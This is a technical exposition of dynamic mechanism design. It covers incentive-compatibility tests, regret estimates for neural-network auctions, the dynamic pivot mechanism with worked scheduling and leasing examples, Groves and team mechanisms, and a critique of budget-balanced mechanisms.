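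In the sale between Ada and Ben, Ada wins against Ben's report of 5 whether she reports 7 or 10. The direct path from her type 10 has length 10, but the path through type 7 has length 0 + 7 = 7. The shorter path sets her payment, so she pays 7 in both cases. If Ben reports 8, Ada wins and pays 10 when she reports 10, and Ben wins and pays 8 when she reports 7. If all four profiles are equally likely, the seller earns 8 on average, compared with 7.5 under the midpoint rule if both bidders were honest.

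When types are single numbers and an agent either wins or loses, the test is much simpler. The outcome rule must be *monotone*, meaning that an agent who wins with one report also wins with every higher one. Suppose a report of 5 wins but a report of 8 loses, and winning costs P more than losing. An agent who values winning at 5 reports honestly only if P is at most 5, and an agent who values it at 8 only if P is at least 8, so no P makes both honest.

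With a monotone rule, the designer can charge a winner the lowest report with which she would still have won, her *threshold payment*, and charge losers nothing. Truthful reporting is then optimal for the same reason as in the second-price auction. With interdependent values, the price is what the object would be worth to her at her lowest winning signal. In both cases, no truthful agent loses money. Bergemann and Välimäki show that if types form a continuous range, the outcome rule determines payments up to a constant. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (2010) extends this to types with several dimensions, provided that each type can be scaled down to one that values nothing. With finitely many types, more than one price can work. If Ben reports 8 and Ada wins with 10 but loses with 7, any price from 7 to 10 makes truthful reporting optimal for her.

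### One lie at a time over many periods

In a mechanism with many periods, an agent can combine lies across periods in a huge number of ways. By the *one-period deviation principle*, the analyst only needs to check plans in which an agent lies once and tells the truth from then on. If no agent can gain from such a plan after every history and at every profile of current types, then no agent can gain by lying in several periods either.

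To see why, take a plan whose last lie comes in period 7. From that period on, the agent lies once and then tells the truth, so replacing the lie with the truth does not lower the agent's payoff. Any remaining lies come in period 6 or earlier, and repeating this step removes them one at a time, from last to first.

An agent could also plan to lie infinitely many times. Suppose such a plan gained 1 in total over telling the truth. If the payoffs in each period are bounded, discounting means that the agent's reports after some distant period change the total by less than 1/2. An agent who told the truth from that period on would still gain at least 1/2 from finitely many lies, which the previous argument rules out. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design: A Myersonian Approach*, allow unbounded payments, so they have to prove a separate version of the principle.

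The fine of 20 for changing a report shows why the analyst must also test histories that contain lies. Suppose Ada's value is 10 in each of two weeks, and she always gets the object and pays 80% of her report. With δ = 0.9, honesty gives her 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. If she reports 4 and then 10, she gets 6.8 − 0.9 × 18 = −9.4. An honest first report followed by a lie also incurs the fine. But if she reports 4 twice, she gets 6.8 + 0.9 × 6.8 = 12.92. An analyst who tests only honest histories would miss this plan. Testing the second week after a report of 4 reveals it, because repeating 4 then gives her 6.8, while reporting 10 gives her −18.

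In the Markov model, the analyst does not need to know whether past reports were true. The procedure is:

1. Compute each agent's continuation values, assuming that everyone is truthful from the next period on.
2. After each history and at each profile of current types, compare the truth with every current lie, counting both today's payoff and the discounted continuation value.
3. At the same profiles, compare the truthful payoff with the payoff from leaving.

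If the mechanism has a last period, the analyst starts there, where the continuation value is zero, and works backward. In the earlier example, a machine is worth 8 a week to Ada if it suits her and nothing otherwise. This time, her chance of finding it suitable is either 25% or 50%, and Ben's weekly value is permanently 3 or 5. In the first week, if Ada reports 50%, she gets the machine and pays Ben's reported value. If she reports 25%, Ben gets it free. In the second week, the owner holds a second-price auction.

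Truthful reporting is best in the second week, whatever happened in the first. If Ada has used the machine and it suits her, she gains 8 minus Ben's value. If she has not used it, she bids her expected value and gains only when the machine has a 50% chance of suiting her and Ben's value is 3. Her gain is then 4 − 3 = 1. That leaves four first-week profiles to test for Ada.

| Ada's chance | Ben's value | Payoff from truth | Payoff from the lie |
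|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| 50% | 5 | −1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.35 | 0 |
| 25% | 3 | 0 | −1 + 0.9 × 1.25 = 0.125 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | −3 + 0.9 × 0.75 = −2.325 |

Ben's first report changes only what Ada pays, so he has no reason to lie. If leaving gives zero, nobody does better by leaving. But the mechanism fails in the third row, where Ada would overstate her chance in order to get a cheap trial. It would still have passed an interim test if she thought Ben's two values equally likely, because she would then expect to lose from that lie. Raising the first-week price from 3 to 3.5 when Ben reports 3 removes the failure and keeps Ada willing to take part.

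The number of histories can grow exponentially with the number of periods, but a short summary of the past is often enough to check the conditions. In *Fair Allocation in Dynamic Mechanism Design*, a seller has promised each of two groups of buyers a minimum share of the items, and the outcome depends on the past only through how much of each promise remains to be met.

Testing lies and exits separately is enough if an agent's payoff from leaving does not depend on her current report. *On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) studies contracts in which that payoff can depend on the report. Suppose a club charges nothing further to members who stay and pays those who leave 15 minus their reported value of staying. A member who values staying at 10 gets 10 if she stays, whatever she reports, and 5 if she reports truthfully and leaves. She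 gains nothing by only lying or only leaving, but she gets 13 if she reports 2 and leaves. In such contracts, the analyst has to test each lie together with each decision about leaving.

### Why the envelope formula is not enough

If types are continuous, the analyst cannot test every lie one by one. Pavan, Segal and Toikka give a formula for how an agent's truthful payoff V must change with her current type. Under their regularity conditions, every truthful mechanism satisfies

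dV/dθ_t = E[Σ_s δ^(s−t) I_(t,s) ∂v(a_s, θ_s)/∂θ_s]

where the sum runs over the current period t and all later periods s. The *impulse response* I_(t,s) measures how much a small rise in today's type raises the type in period s. If next week's type is φ times today's plus a random shock, for example, the impulse response after k weeks is φ^k. Pavan, Segal and Toikka average over the others' types, while the version for within-period EPIC holds the others' current types fixed.

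This *envelope formula* contains no payments, so the analyst can use it to calculate them from the outcome rule. But it ensures only that a very small lie has no first-order effect on the agent's payoff, which is also true when the truth is the agent's worst report.

For example, suppose an agent of type θ reports r once and receives r units today and 1 − r units next week. A unit is worth θ today and φθ next week on average. With δ = 0.9, the units she receives are worth θX(r) in total, where

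X(r) = r + 0.9φ(1 − r)

Under the payments the formula gives, her payoff changes with her report r at the rate (θ − r)X′(r), which is always zero at r = θ. If φ is 0.5, X(r) = 0.45 + 0.55r, so her payoff rises until r reaches θ and falls afterwards. If φ is 1.2, X(r) = 1.08 − 0.08r, so the pattern reverses and any lie gives her a higher payoff than the truth.

The missing condition follows from comparing two agents who start with the same payoff. Let D(s; r) be the rate at which the payoff from reporting r rises with the true type when that type is s. An honest agent of type r gets V(r). If her true type were θ and she still reported r, she would get V(r) plus the integral of D(s; r) from r to θ. An honest agent of type θ gets V(r) plus the integral of D(s; s) over the same range. Truth is therefore at least as good as the lie exactly when

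∫_r^θ [D(s; s) − D(s; r)] ds ≥ 0

Pavan, Segal and Toikka call this *integral monotonicity*. For Markov types, they prove that an outcome rule has payments that make truthful reporting optimal if and only if the inequality holds for every true type and every lie. Yoon derives the two-period case with elementary calculus. In the example, D(s; r) is X(r), so the condition requires that X never decrease.

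The inequality can be hard to verify, so Pavan, Segal and Toikka also list stricter conditions that are easier to check. The strictest is that a higher report must not reduce the quantity in any period. The example with φ = 0.5 violates this condition because a higher report reduces next week's quantity, even though truthful reporting is optimal. The example satisfies a milder condition, which requires only that a higher report raise the average quantity, with each period weighted by its discount factor and impulse response.

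### Measuring regret when exact checks are too large

Computer scientists now train neural networks to choose outcomes and payments in auctions with many items. Exact checks of such auctions are often out of reach, so researchers measure how far they are from EPIC. The *ex-post regret* of agent i at profile θ is her largest gain from a lie:

max_r U_i(r, θ_-i; θ) − U_i(θ_i, θ_-i; θ)

A mechanism is EPIC if and only if every agent's regret is zero at every profile. In the midpoint auction, Ada's regret is 1.5 at one profile and zero at the other three.

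Researchers usually report average regret over a sample of profiles, which can hide large gains at rare ones. A bidder who could gain 1.5 at one profile in a hundred, and nothing at the others, has an average regret of only 0.015. Finding the best lie is also hard, even at a single profile. With ten items and 1,000 possible values to report for each, a bidder has 10^30 reports to choose from. The usual programs start from randomly chosen reports and improve each in small steps, so they can stop at a lie that is good but far from the best. The gain they find is therefore a lower bound on the true regret.

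*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows how low these estimates can be. Its method first looks for the best lie about each item separately, which takes 10,000 trials per bidder instead of 10^30. The largest gain found this way is a guaranteed lower bound on the true regret. The method then combines these lies and uses them as starting points for a fuller search. The table gives results for three systems, with three bidders, ten items and values uniform between 0 and 1.

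| System | Regret with its original search | Regret found by You and colleagues | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer's regret is about 70 times the original estimate, so its higher revenue depends on bidders passing up large gains from lying. For ALGnet, the best lie about a single item gains 0.00217, which is more than the original search found when it considered all lies. With five bidders, the new search finds a regret of 0.00525 for ALGnet in 1.19 hours, while a search from 1,000 random starting points takes 216.9 hours to find a regret of 0.00524.

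Even if a search finds no profitable lie, that does not prove that none exists. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) reports an average regret of $19.60 for one of its auctions and zero for another, but warns that neither figure establishes truthfulness. Regret can also remain when an auction uses VCG-style payments but only approximates the best outcome. In *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026), where the auction chooses outcomes using 50 random samples, one bidder's average relative regret ranges from about 7% to just under 15%, depending on the prompt.

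Other methods guarantee exact truthfulness. *GemNet* (2024) offers each bidder a menu of bundles whose prices do not depend on her own report, and gives her the bundle that is best for her according to that report. She then has no reason to lie, but two bidders may choose the same item. GemNet therefore adjusts the prices after training until the choices are compatible, with a safety margin, at a selected set of bidder values. Because the network's output can change only at a limited rate, the choices are then also compatible at all the values in between.

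Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, apply the monotonicity test to the sale of one object. They train a small network to choose the winner, then use exact optimisation programs to search for any profile at which a winner would lose the object by raising her bid. With n bidders this takes n² programs, one for each bidder and each way she could lose, either to a particular rival or because nobody gets the object. If none of the programs finds such a profile, the rule is monotone everywhere, and threshold payments make the auction EPIC and EPIR.

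If a program finds a violation, Guo and colleagues use it to train the network further. If that fails, they apply a repair after the bids arrive. They compute the highest bid with which the chosen winner would still lose, given the others' bids. They sell to her only if she bids more than that, and charge her at least that much. With two bidders, their auctions earn on average 0.26% less than an upper bound on the revenue of any truthful auction. A version of RegretNet that passes the same exact test falls 2.7% short of the bound. With five bidders, the gap is 0.87% for their method, and checking ten of the larger RegretNet auctions took between 21 and 100 minutes.

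An auction's revenue can also show that bidders can gain by lying, even if no one has found a profitable lie. Jiang and colleagues compute an upper bound on the revenue of any truthful, individually rational auction. For two items, the bound is within 1.8% of GemNet's revenue with two bidders and within 3.7% with three, so GemNet's auctions are close to the best possible. RegretNet's revenue can exceed the bound, and when it does, some bidder must be able to gain by lying. Revenue below the bound doesn't show that an auction is truthful. With honest bidders, the midpoint auction earns less than a truthful auction can, but Ada still gains by lying at one profile.

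## The dynamic pivot mechanism

The *dynamic pivot mechanism* carries out the efficient policy and satisfies both within-period conditions. Bergemann and Välimäki obtained it by extending the VCG mechanism, which gives each truthful agent her marginal contribution to a single decision. In the dynamic version, after any history, an agent's expected payoff from then on equals her marginal contribution from then on. Computing marginal contributions once and settling all payments at the start would not work as well, because agents keep learning and can leave, which would soon make the calculations out of date.

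Let W(θ) be the largest expected total value, discounted over time, that the agents can have when their current types are θ. It satisfies

W(θ) = max_a { Σ_j v_j(a, θ_j) + δ E[W(θ′) | a, θ] }

where θ′ stands for next period's types. Let a* be the outcome that reaches this maximum. W_-i(θ_-i) is the same quantity for the others alone, and a*_-i is the outcome that is best for them. Agent i's marginal contribution is M_i(θ) = W(θ) − W_-i(θ_-i).

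To spread M_i over time, subtract from it what the agent can expect from tomorrow on. This gives her *per-period marginal contribution*:

m_i(θ) = M_i(θ) − δ E[M_i(θ′) | a*, θ]

If she gets m_i in every period, her payoffs from any point on add up to M_i. Her payment must therefore be her value for today's outcome minus m_i. Substituting the definitions of M_i and W gives

p_i(θ) = W_-i(θ_-i) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a*, θ_j) − δ E[W_-i(θ′_-i) | a*, θ_-i]

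The first term is what the others could expect if she left now. The two terms after it are what they would get if she took part in today's decision and left tomorrow. She therefore pays only for the effect of today's decision and pays for tomorrow's when it comes. Writing out W_-i for today separates the payment into a current and a future loss:

p_i(θ) = Σ_{j≠i} [v_j(a*_-i, θ_j) − v_j(a*, θ_j)] + δ { E[W_-i(θ′_-i) | a*_-i, θ_-i] − E[W_-i(θ′_-i) | a*, θ_-i] }

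In the two-week lease from the section on within-period conditions, Ada tries a machine that may or may not suit her, and Ben values it at 5 a week. The efficient policy gives it to Ada first. Her use of it this week makes Ben lose 5 this week but nothing next week, because he could still have the machine then. Ada therefore pays 5. If the machine suits her, she pays another 5 to keep it for the second week. Her expected payoff is 4 − 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.35, which is the efficient total of 9.85 minus the 9.5 that Ben would get alone.

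If outcomes do not affect how types change, the future loss is zero and the mechanism repeats VCG in each period. This is why two successive second-price auctions passed the test when neither bidder's value depended on who had won before.

The payment depends on the current reports but not on the history. The designer has to commit only to the current period's payments, because the efficient policy remains efficient when he recomputes it later. Bergemann and Välimäki contrast this with a revenue-maximising seller, who typically has to commit to a long contract.

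### Scheduling three tasks

Three agents share a facility that completes one task a week. The tasks are worth 10, 6 and 2 to their owners at the time of completion, and δ is 0.9. The efficient policy completes the most valuable task first, for a total of

10 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 2 = 17.02

Without the owner of the task worth 10, the others would get 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.80. With her, they get nothing this week and start next week, which is worth 0.9 × 7.80 = 7.02 today. She pays the difference, 0.78.

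| Task value | Week completed | Others' total without this agent | Payment on completion | Payoff, discounted to week 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 7.80 | 0.78 | 10 − 0.78 = 9.22 |
| 6 | 2 | 11.80 | 0.20 | 0.9 × 5.80 = 5.22 |
| 2 | 3 | 15.40 | 0 | 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 |

Each payoff is 17.02 minus the others' total, so the owner of the 10 task gets 17.02 − 7.80 = 9.22. If there were only one week to allocate, she would pay 6, because the owner of the 6 task would lose his chance instead of only having to wait, as he does here.

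He could go first by claiming a value above 10, but he would then pay 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × 2) = 1.18 and keep 4.82 instead of 5.22. Finishing a week earlier is worth 0.60 to him, but he would pay 1.00 more, the amount the owner of the 10 task loses by waiting.

In this example, the agents would reach the same prices by bidding in a weekly ascending auction. The last remaining agent pays nothing. When the 6 and 2 tasks remain, the owner of the 2 task will pay up to 0.20 to avoid a week's delay. When all three remain, the owner of the 6 task expects 5.22 from waiting, so he drops out when the price reaches 6 − 5.22 = 0.78.

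Ordinary auctions can be inefficient when an agent has more than one task. Suppose one agent has a new task worth 10 every week, with no end date, and her rival has a single task worth 6. The efficient policy never completes the rival's task, and the pivot mechanism charges the first agent 0.60 a week for delaying it. In weekly auctions, a rival who expected never to win would bid up to 6 each time, so she would keep 4 a week, or 40 in total. If she let him win once, she would have the facility for free from the next week on, which is worth 90 to her. She therefore lets him win, and total value falls from 100 to 96. Under the pivot mechanism she gets 94 by keeping the facility, so she has no reason to let him go first.

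### Leasing to bidders who are still learning

Bergemann and Välimäki also apply the mechanism to an object leased repeatedly with no end date, where only the current holder learns about its value. While agent i holds it, the others learn nothing, so their prospects without her are the same next week as this week. Her payment becomes

p_i = (1 − δ) W_-i

and the losers pay nothing. With two bidders, this is the rival's current expected value, as in a second-price auction, though the winner may be the bidder with the lower current value.

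With three bidders the price can be higher than any rival's expected value. Suppose the machine is worth 10 a week to Ada and 5 to Ben. It is worth either 8 or nothing to Cleo, with equal chances, and she can find out by using it for a week. Without Ada, the best policy is to let Cleo try it and to switch to Ben if it does not suit her. This is worth

4 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50) = 62.5

so Ada pays 6.25 a week, although neither rival expects more than 5 from the current week. The extra 1.25 reflects the option of switching back to Ben. The price also stays the same for as long as Ada keeps the machine, even if her own value changes.

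The efficient policy gives each bidder an index and leases the machine to the bidder with the highest index. The index is the largest discounted value per discounted week that the bidder can provide if the designer may stop at any time. For Cleo, one trial followed by permanent use if it succeeds gives 40/5.5, or about 7.27, so she should get a trial before any rival with a permanent value below 7.27, even though her expected value is 4.

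### Why truthful reporting is best

By the one-period deviation principle, we need only consider an agent who lies today and reports truthfully from tomorrow on. Suppose the true types are θ and her report r_i leads to outcome a.

1. From tomorrow on she can expect her marginal contribution, so the lie gives her

   v_i(a, θ_i) − p_i(r_i, θ_-i) + δ E[M_i(θ′) | a, θ]

2. Inserting the payment formula turns this into

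   v_i(a, θ_i) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a, θ_j) + δ E[W_-i(θ′_-i) | a, θ_-i] − W_-i(θ_-i) + δ E[M_i(θ′) | a, θ]

This step uses the assumption of *private values*. The designer computes the other agents' values from their own truthful reports, so the agent's lie affects those values only by changing the outcome.

3. Since M_i(θ′) = W(θ′) − W_-i(θ′_-i), the two forecasts of W_-i cancel, leaving

   v_i(a, θ_i) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a, θ_j) + δ E[W(θ′) | a, θ] − W_-i(θ_-i)

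This step uses *independent type transitions*. The designer's forecast from the reports equals the forecast from the true types because the other agents' next types depend only on their own current types and the outcome.

4. The first three terms are the total value of choosing a today and following the efficient policy afterwards. By definition this is at most W(θ), so the lie gives her at most W(θ) − W_-i(θ_-i) = M_i(θ). The truth gives her exactly M_i(θ).

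The argument holds whatever the others' current types are. It also holds after any history, including one in which she has lied, because neither the payment nor her marginal contribution depends on past reports.

A small change to the lease example shows why step 3 needs independence. Ada values the machine at 10 this week and at nothing next week. Ben values it at 4 this week. Next week he will value it at 9 if he has practised on it and at 4 otherwise, but only Ada knows that practice would help. If she reveals this, she pays (4 + 0.9 × 9) − 0.9 × 4 = 8.5. If she says that practice is useless, she still gets the machine but pays only 4. Step 2 fails similarly when her type affects how much the others value an outcome, and that case needs different payments.

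### Why no agent wants to leave

The argument is the one for VCG with a single decision. If an agent's presence does not take away any of the others' options, the designer could still follow the policy that is best for them, for a total value of W_-i(θ_-i) + w_i(θ), where w_i(θ) is her outside option. The efficient policy does at least as well, so

W(θ) ≥ W_-i(θ_-i) + w_i(θ)

and therefore M_i(θ) ≥ w_i(θ). Her payoff from staying is M_i(θ) after every history and at every profile of current types, so the mechanism is within-period EPIR.

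The payments are never negative if the others could also choose a* without her, because a*_-i is at least as good for them. An auctioneer therefore needs no outside money. Yoon (2015) points out in *On budget balance of the dynamic pivot mechanism* that trade does not meet this condition, because the buyer gets nothing without the seller and the seller cannot sell without the buyer. Whenever they trade, the mechanism runs a deficit equal to the gain from the trade, as VCG does for a single trade.

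Several periods of trade can make this deficit easier to cover. In a two-period example without discounting from Yoon's introduction to the field, both traders draw new values between 0 and 1 in each period, and the expected deficit is 1/6 per period. Even a trader with no prospect of gain in the first period expects to gain 1/6 in the second, so each will pay an entry fee of 1/6, and the two fees cover the expected deficit for both periods. But if the traders keep their first values for both periods, a seller with a value of 1 and a buyer with a value of 0 both expect to gain nothing. The mechanism then cannot charge either trader a fee and has an expected deficit of 1/3.

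Persistence matters less when there is no end date. If each trader's value is 0 or 1, with both equally likely at the start, and stays the same from one period to the next with probability α, fees can cover the expected deficit when δ is at least 1/(3 − 2α), or about 0.83 for α = 0.9. Yoon proves more generally that fees suffice for patient enough agents if outcomes do not affect how types change, every combination of types can eventually lead to every other, and types do not follow a fixed cycle.

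These fees balance the budget only on average. They also weaken the participation guarantee at the start, because the condition on the fee averages over the others' first types. A trader who learned those types before paying might refuse, unless she was patient enough.

### What makes the mechanism unique

Many other payment schedules give the same incentives. The designer could charge the owner of the 10 task about 0.87 a week after completion instead of 0.78 on completion, since both have the same present value. Bergemann and Välimäki exclude such schedules with an *efficient exit* condition, under which an agent who can no longer affect any decision neither pays nor receives anything. They prove that, if preferences are diverse enough, the pivot mechanism is the only efficient mechanism that satisfies both this condition and within-period EPIC and EPIR.

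*Diverse preferences* requires two kinds of type to be possible for every agent. An agent of the first kind values nothing, now or later. An agent of the second kind, a visitor, values one particular outcome today at some amount x and values nothing else, today or later. The visitor type must be possible for every outcome and every non-negative x.

These types determine the price. Suppose a visitor wants to use the facility this week, before the tasks worth 10, 6 and 2. Serving him delays those tasks by a week, which lowers their total value by 0.1 × 17.02, or about 1.70. The efficient policy serves him only if x is at least that much. Visitors with different values of x who are served must all pay the same price, or they would imitate whichever of them paid least.

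Only a price of 1.70 meets all the conditions. If the price were 2, the mechanism would serve a visitor with a value of 1.80, who would lose 0.20, violating EPIR. If the price were 1.50, a visitor with a value of 1.60 should not get the week, but he could gain 0.10 by claiming a value of 3. Paying him 0.10 to be honest would not solve the problem, because an agent who wanted nothing would claim to be that visitor and collect the money. Efficient exit gives that agent nothing if he tells the truth.

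The same types also determine what longer-lived agents pay. If such an agent could get today's outcome for less than the pivot price, a visitor would copy her report, so no payment is below the pivot price. To see that none is above it, suppose that an agent's total payoff fell short of her marginal contribution by 0.10. She could copy a visitor today and get the same outcome at the pivot price. If that does not help her, her expected shortfall from tomorrow on must be at least 0.10/0.9, or about 0.11. The same argument applies in each later period, so the shortfall grows without limit until she would rather leave. Her payoff therefore cannot be less than her marginal contribution, so she never pays more than the pivot price.

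The proof needs these types to be possible, but the agents' actual types need never turn into them. With diverse preferences, however, Yoon's method of covering the deficit in trade generally fails, because a trader may already know that she will never gain anything and so refuse to pay an entry fee. The method can still work if no trader starts out as that type and the chance of becoming one is small.

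### The wider class of Groves mechanisms

Truthfulness and efficiency alone leave part of the payment open. Let V_-i(θ) be the others' expected discounted value under the efficient policy. In a *dynamic Groves mechanism*, agent i's expected discounted payments from now on are

Z_i(θ) = Φ_i(θ_-i) − V_-i(θ)

where Φ_i is any function of the others' current types. Her payoff is then W(θ) − Φ_i(θ_-i). She wants the total W to be as large as possible and cannot influence Φ_i today. The pivot mechanism is the case in which Φ_i equals W_-i.

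Yoon shows that these are the only efficient mechanisms that satisfy within-period EPIC, if agents may have any preferences and payments depend only on current reports. The proof follows Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont's 1977 proof for a single decision. Cavallo had published essentially the same analysis in 2008.

Yoon first compares two types of agent i that lead to the same outcome today and give the same chances of each type tomorrow. The expected total payment must be the same for both, because otherwise agent i would gain by reporting one type when it has the other.

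Suppose that some efficient and truthful mechanism is not a Groves mechanism. Then there are two types of agent i, s and t, for which the payment of s minus the payment of t is smaller than the Groves formula allows, by some amount ε. Yoon constructs a third type for which the outcome of t gives a larger total value than the outcome of s, by less than ε, and every other outcome is much worse. After the outcome of s or t, the agent's future types have the same probabilities as if he had been that type.

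Efficiency gives the constructed type the outcome of t, so he must pay what t pays. By claiming to be s, he would reduce total value by less than ε but save ε more than the Groves formula allows. He would therefore lie, which contradicts the assumption that the mechanism is truthful. Yoon notes that the result also holds for some narrower sets of preferences, such as continuous or concave ones.

### What rival mechanisms offer participants

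Setting Φ_i to zero gives the *team mechanism*, which pays each agent the current value that the others receive. Each agent's payoff is then the total W. If the total is never negative and the outside option is zero, no agent wants to leave after any history. But the mechanism is expensive. In the scheduling example, the tasks are worth 17.02 in total and each of the three agents ends up with 17.02, so someone else has to supply 34.04.

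Cavallo, Parkes and Singh proposed payments of this kind in 2006, along with a version that adds a charge to recover money. Bergemann and Välimäki report that the version without the charge satisfies the participation constraint ex post after every history, while the version with the charge satisfies it only ex ante.

A charge set in advance can turn out too high. Suppose the owner of the task worth 2 thinks it equally likely that the other two tasks are worth 10 and 6 or that both are worthless. Without her, the others would get 15.40 or nothing, so the designer charges her the average, 7.70, and then makes the team payments. On average she gains (17.02 + 2)/2 − 7.70 = 1.81. But if the other tasks are worthless, she ends up with 2 − 7.70 = −5.70. The pivot mechanism would charge her nothing in either case.

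In Athey and Segal's *balanced team mechanism*, by contrast, an agent's payment in each period is the amount by which her new report changes the others' expected total value. The designer computes this amount from the types the others reported in the previous period, and the others share the cost equally. As in their buyer-seller example, the payment is zero on average if she is truthful, so the others cannot influence what they expect to pay her.

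Athey and Segal's mechanism balances the budget in every period, but truthful reporting is optimal only in the Bayesian sense, because an agent's payment reflects the others' old types rather than their current ones. The mechanism secures interim participation for patient agents under conditions on how types change over the long run. The pivot mechanism's participation guarantee does not depend on patience or on such conditions.

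| Efficient mechanism | Truthfulness | Participation | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pivot | Within-period EPIC | Within-period EPIR | Surplus in auctions, deficit in trade |
| Team | Within-period EPIC | Within-period EPIR if total value is never negative | Large deficit |
| Team with an advance charge | Not affected by a fixed charge | Ex ante | Depends on the charge |
| Balanced team | Bayesian | Interim, for patient agents and suitable type changes | Balanced in every period |

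### A criticism of the balanced mechanism

Honesty can be fragile when truth-telling is optimal only on average. Csóka (2021), in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, shows this with an example in which several agents decide on a project. If it goes ahead, Blue and Red each get 4 if their own final type is high and 1 if it is low, while Green loses 6. Going ahead is efficient only if both types are high. Before the decision, Blue and Red report in each round how likely their own type is to be high.

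When Blue raises his reported probability, the project becomes more likely, which costs the others 4 − 6 = −2 in the event that Red is high too. The balanced team mechanism therefore pays him

2 × (Red's last report) × (Blue's last report − Blue's new report)

Blue in effect trades a good whose price is twice Red's last report. He sells when he lowers his probability and buys when he raises it. Red trades the same way at a price Blue sets.

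Suppose there are two rounds of reports, and Blue and Red each start with an even chance of having a high type. Both report 0 in the first round and receive 0.5. The price is now zero, so both can report 1 in the second round without paying, and the project goes ahead whatever their types are. With five agents, Blue and Red each expect 2.875 instead of the 1 they would get by reporting honestly. Expected total value falls from 0.5 to −1, and Green is certain to lose 6 before payments.

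With more rounds, they can alternate between reporting 1 and 0. Each then receives 2 in every second round and keeps 1.5 of it after paying his share of the other's reward. The other three agents supply the money.

Blue gains nothing from this plan if Red is honest, so truth-telling remains an equilibrium, as Athey and Segal proved. That equilibrium depends on Blue's belief that Red's last report is the best forecast of Red's next one. If that report was 0 and the final round is next, Blue can claim that his type is certainly high. He loses nothing if Red turns out to be low, and gains if Red reports a high type. Truthful reporting is therefore *weakly dominated*, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Csóka also objects to the assumption that agents know nothing about one another beyond the public record, and argues that even slightly better information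 can destroy the truthful equilibrium.

This criticism does not apply to the pivot mechanism, where truthful reporting is best whatever the others' current types are. It would pay nothing for the early reports and would charge Blue and Red 2 each if the project went ahead, so an agent with a low type would lose 1 by helping it go ahead. But even when both types are high, the pivot mechanism collects 4 from a group that gains only 2 from the project, a loss of money that the balanced mechanism avoids.

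Csóka proposes a different mechanism, intended to keep the efficient decisions while resisting collusion and requiring weaker assumptions about what agents know. It is designed to have a Nash equilibrium with guaranteed expected payoffs. It coincides with Athey and Segal's mechanism only when there are two agents and their types do not change randomly in the same round.

### A version for a seller who wants revenue

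In *Optimal Dynamic Mechanism Design and the Virtual Pivot Mechanism*, Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh (2011) adapt the pivot mechanism to maximise profit. They assume that an agent's value is the product or sum of two parts, one that depends on her first signal and one that depends on later signals. A retailer, for example, may know her profit margin from the start and learn about demand over time. The *virtual pivot mechanism* maximises an adjusted sum of values in which each agent's weight depends on her first report. An agent can pay more at the start to get a larger weight, and so a larger share of later allocations.

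With one buyer, this becomes a menu of contracts. She chooses a price above the production cost, pays a fee that is higher for lower prices, and can then buy at her chosen price in every period, even if the seller knows that her values will rise. Under the separability assumption, the mechanism satisfies within-period EPIC and EPIR and earns as much expected profit as any mechanism that satisfies only the Bayesian conditions.

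## Regret and losses after later types are known

The dynamic pivot mechanism gives each agent her marginal contribution on average over what happens later, so she can still end up with a loss. Bergemann and Välimäki illustrate their payments with an object that may be worth holding back, and the following numbers fit their example. A single object can be allocated only once, to Ada or Ben, this week or next. It is worth 0.4 to Ben in either week. It is worth either 1 or 0 to Ada, with equal probability, and she will learn which next week. The discount factor is 0.9.

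Giving the object to Ada now is worth 0.5 on average, and giving it to Ben is worth 0.4. Waiting a week and then choosing is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.63, so the efficient policy waits. Each bidder's presence delays the other's use of the object, so the mechanism charges each bidder a tenth of the other's current expected value. Ben pays 0.05 this week, and Ada pays 0.04. Next week they bid in a second-price auction. Over both weeks, Ben expects a net payoff of 0.63 − 0.5 = 0.13, and Ada expects 0.63 − 0.4 = 0.23.

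The next table compares each bidder's actual payoff with the highest payoff the bidder could have got from any first report, had they known what Ada would learn.

| Ada's value | Ben's total | Ben's best total in hindsight | Ada's total | Ada's best total in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0 |

A bidder who does not win loses the first week's payment. If Ada's value turns out to be 0, she wishes she had reported 0 at the start, because Ben would have got the object at once and she would have paid nothing. If her value turns out to be 1, she wishes she had claimed to be certain of that, because she would have got the object a week earlier for 0.4. So she regrets her honest report in both cases, although it was her best report when she made it.

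Neither bidder wants to leave in the second week, however, since the first payment is gone and the auction cannot hurt them.

A refund can cover some of these losses. Suppose that in the first week the designer gives each bidder a tenth of the other's report. Reporting truthfully is still best, because a bidder's own report doesn't affect the refund. The loser now breaks even, and the designer's expected revenue falls from 0.27 to 0.18. But if Ada starts with a 90% chance of a high value, under the efficient policy she buys the object at once for 0.4, and a refund of 0.04 covers little of her loss if the object proves worthless.

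### Whose forecast the mechanism uses

The within-period conditions require the designer and the agents to have the same forecasts of how types change. When their forecasts differ, participation or truthfulness can fail.

Suppose Ada reports her 50% chance honestly, but Ben thinks her chance is 90%. By his estimate, he would pay 0.05 for a 10% chance of a gain worth 0.36 today, an expected loss of 0.014. He therefore leaves, and the designer gives Ada the object at once. If Ada's figure is right, the expected total falls from 0.63 to 0.5. Ben stays only if he thinks her chance is below about 86%.

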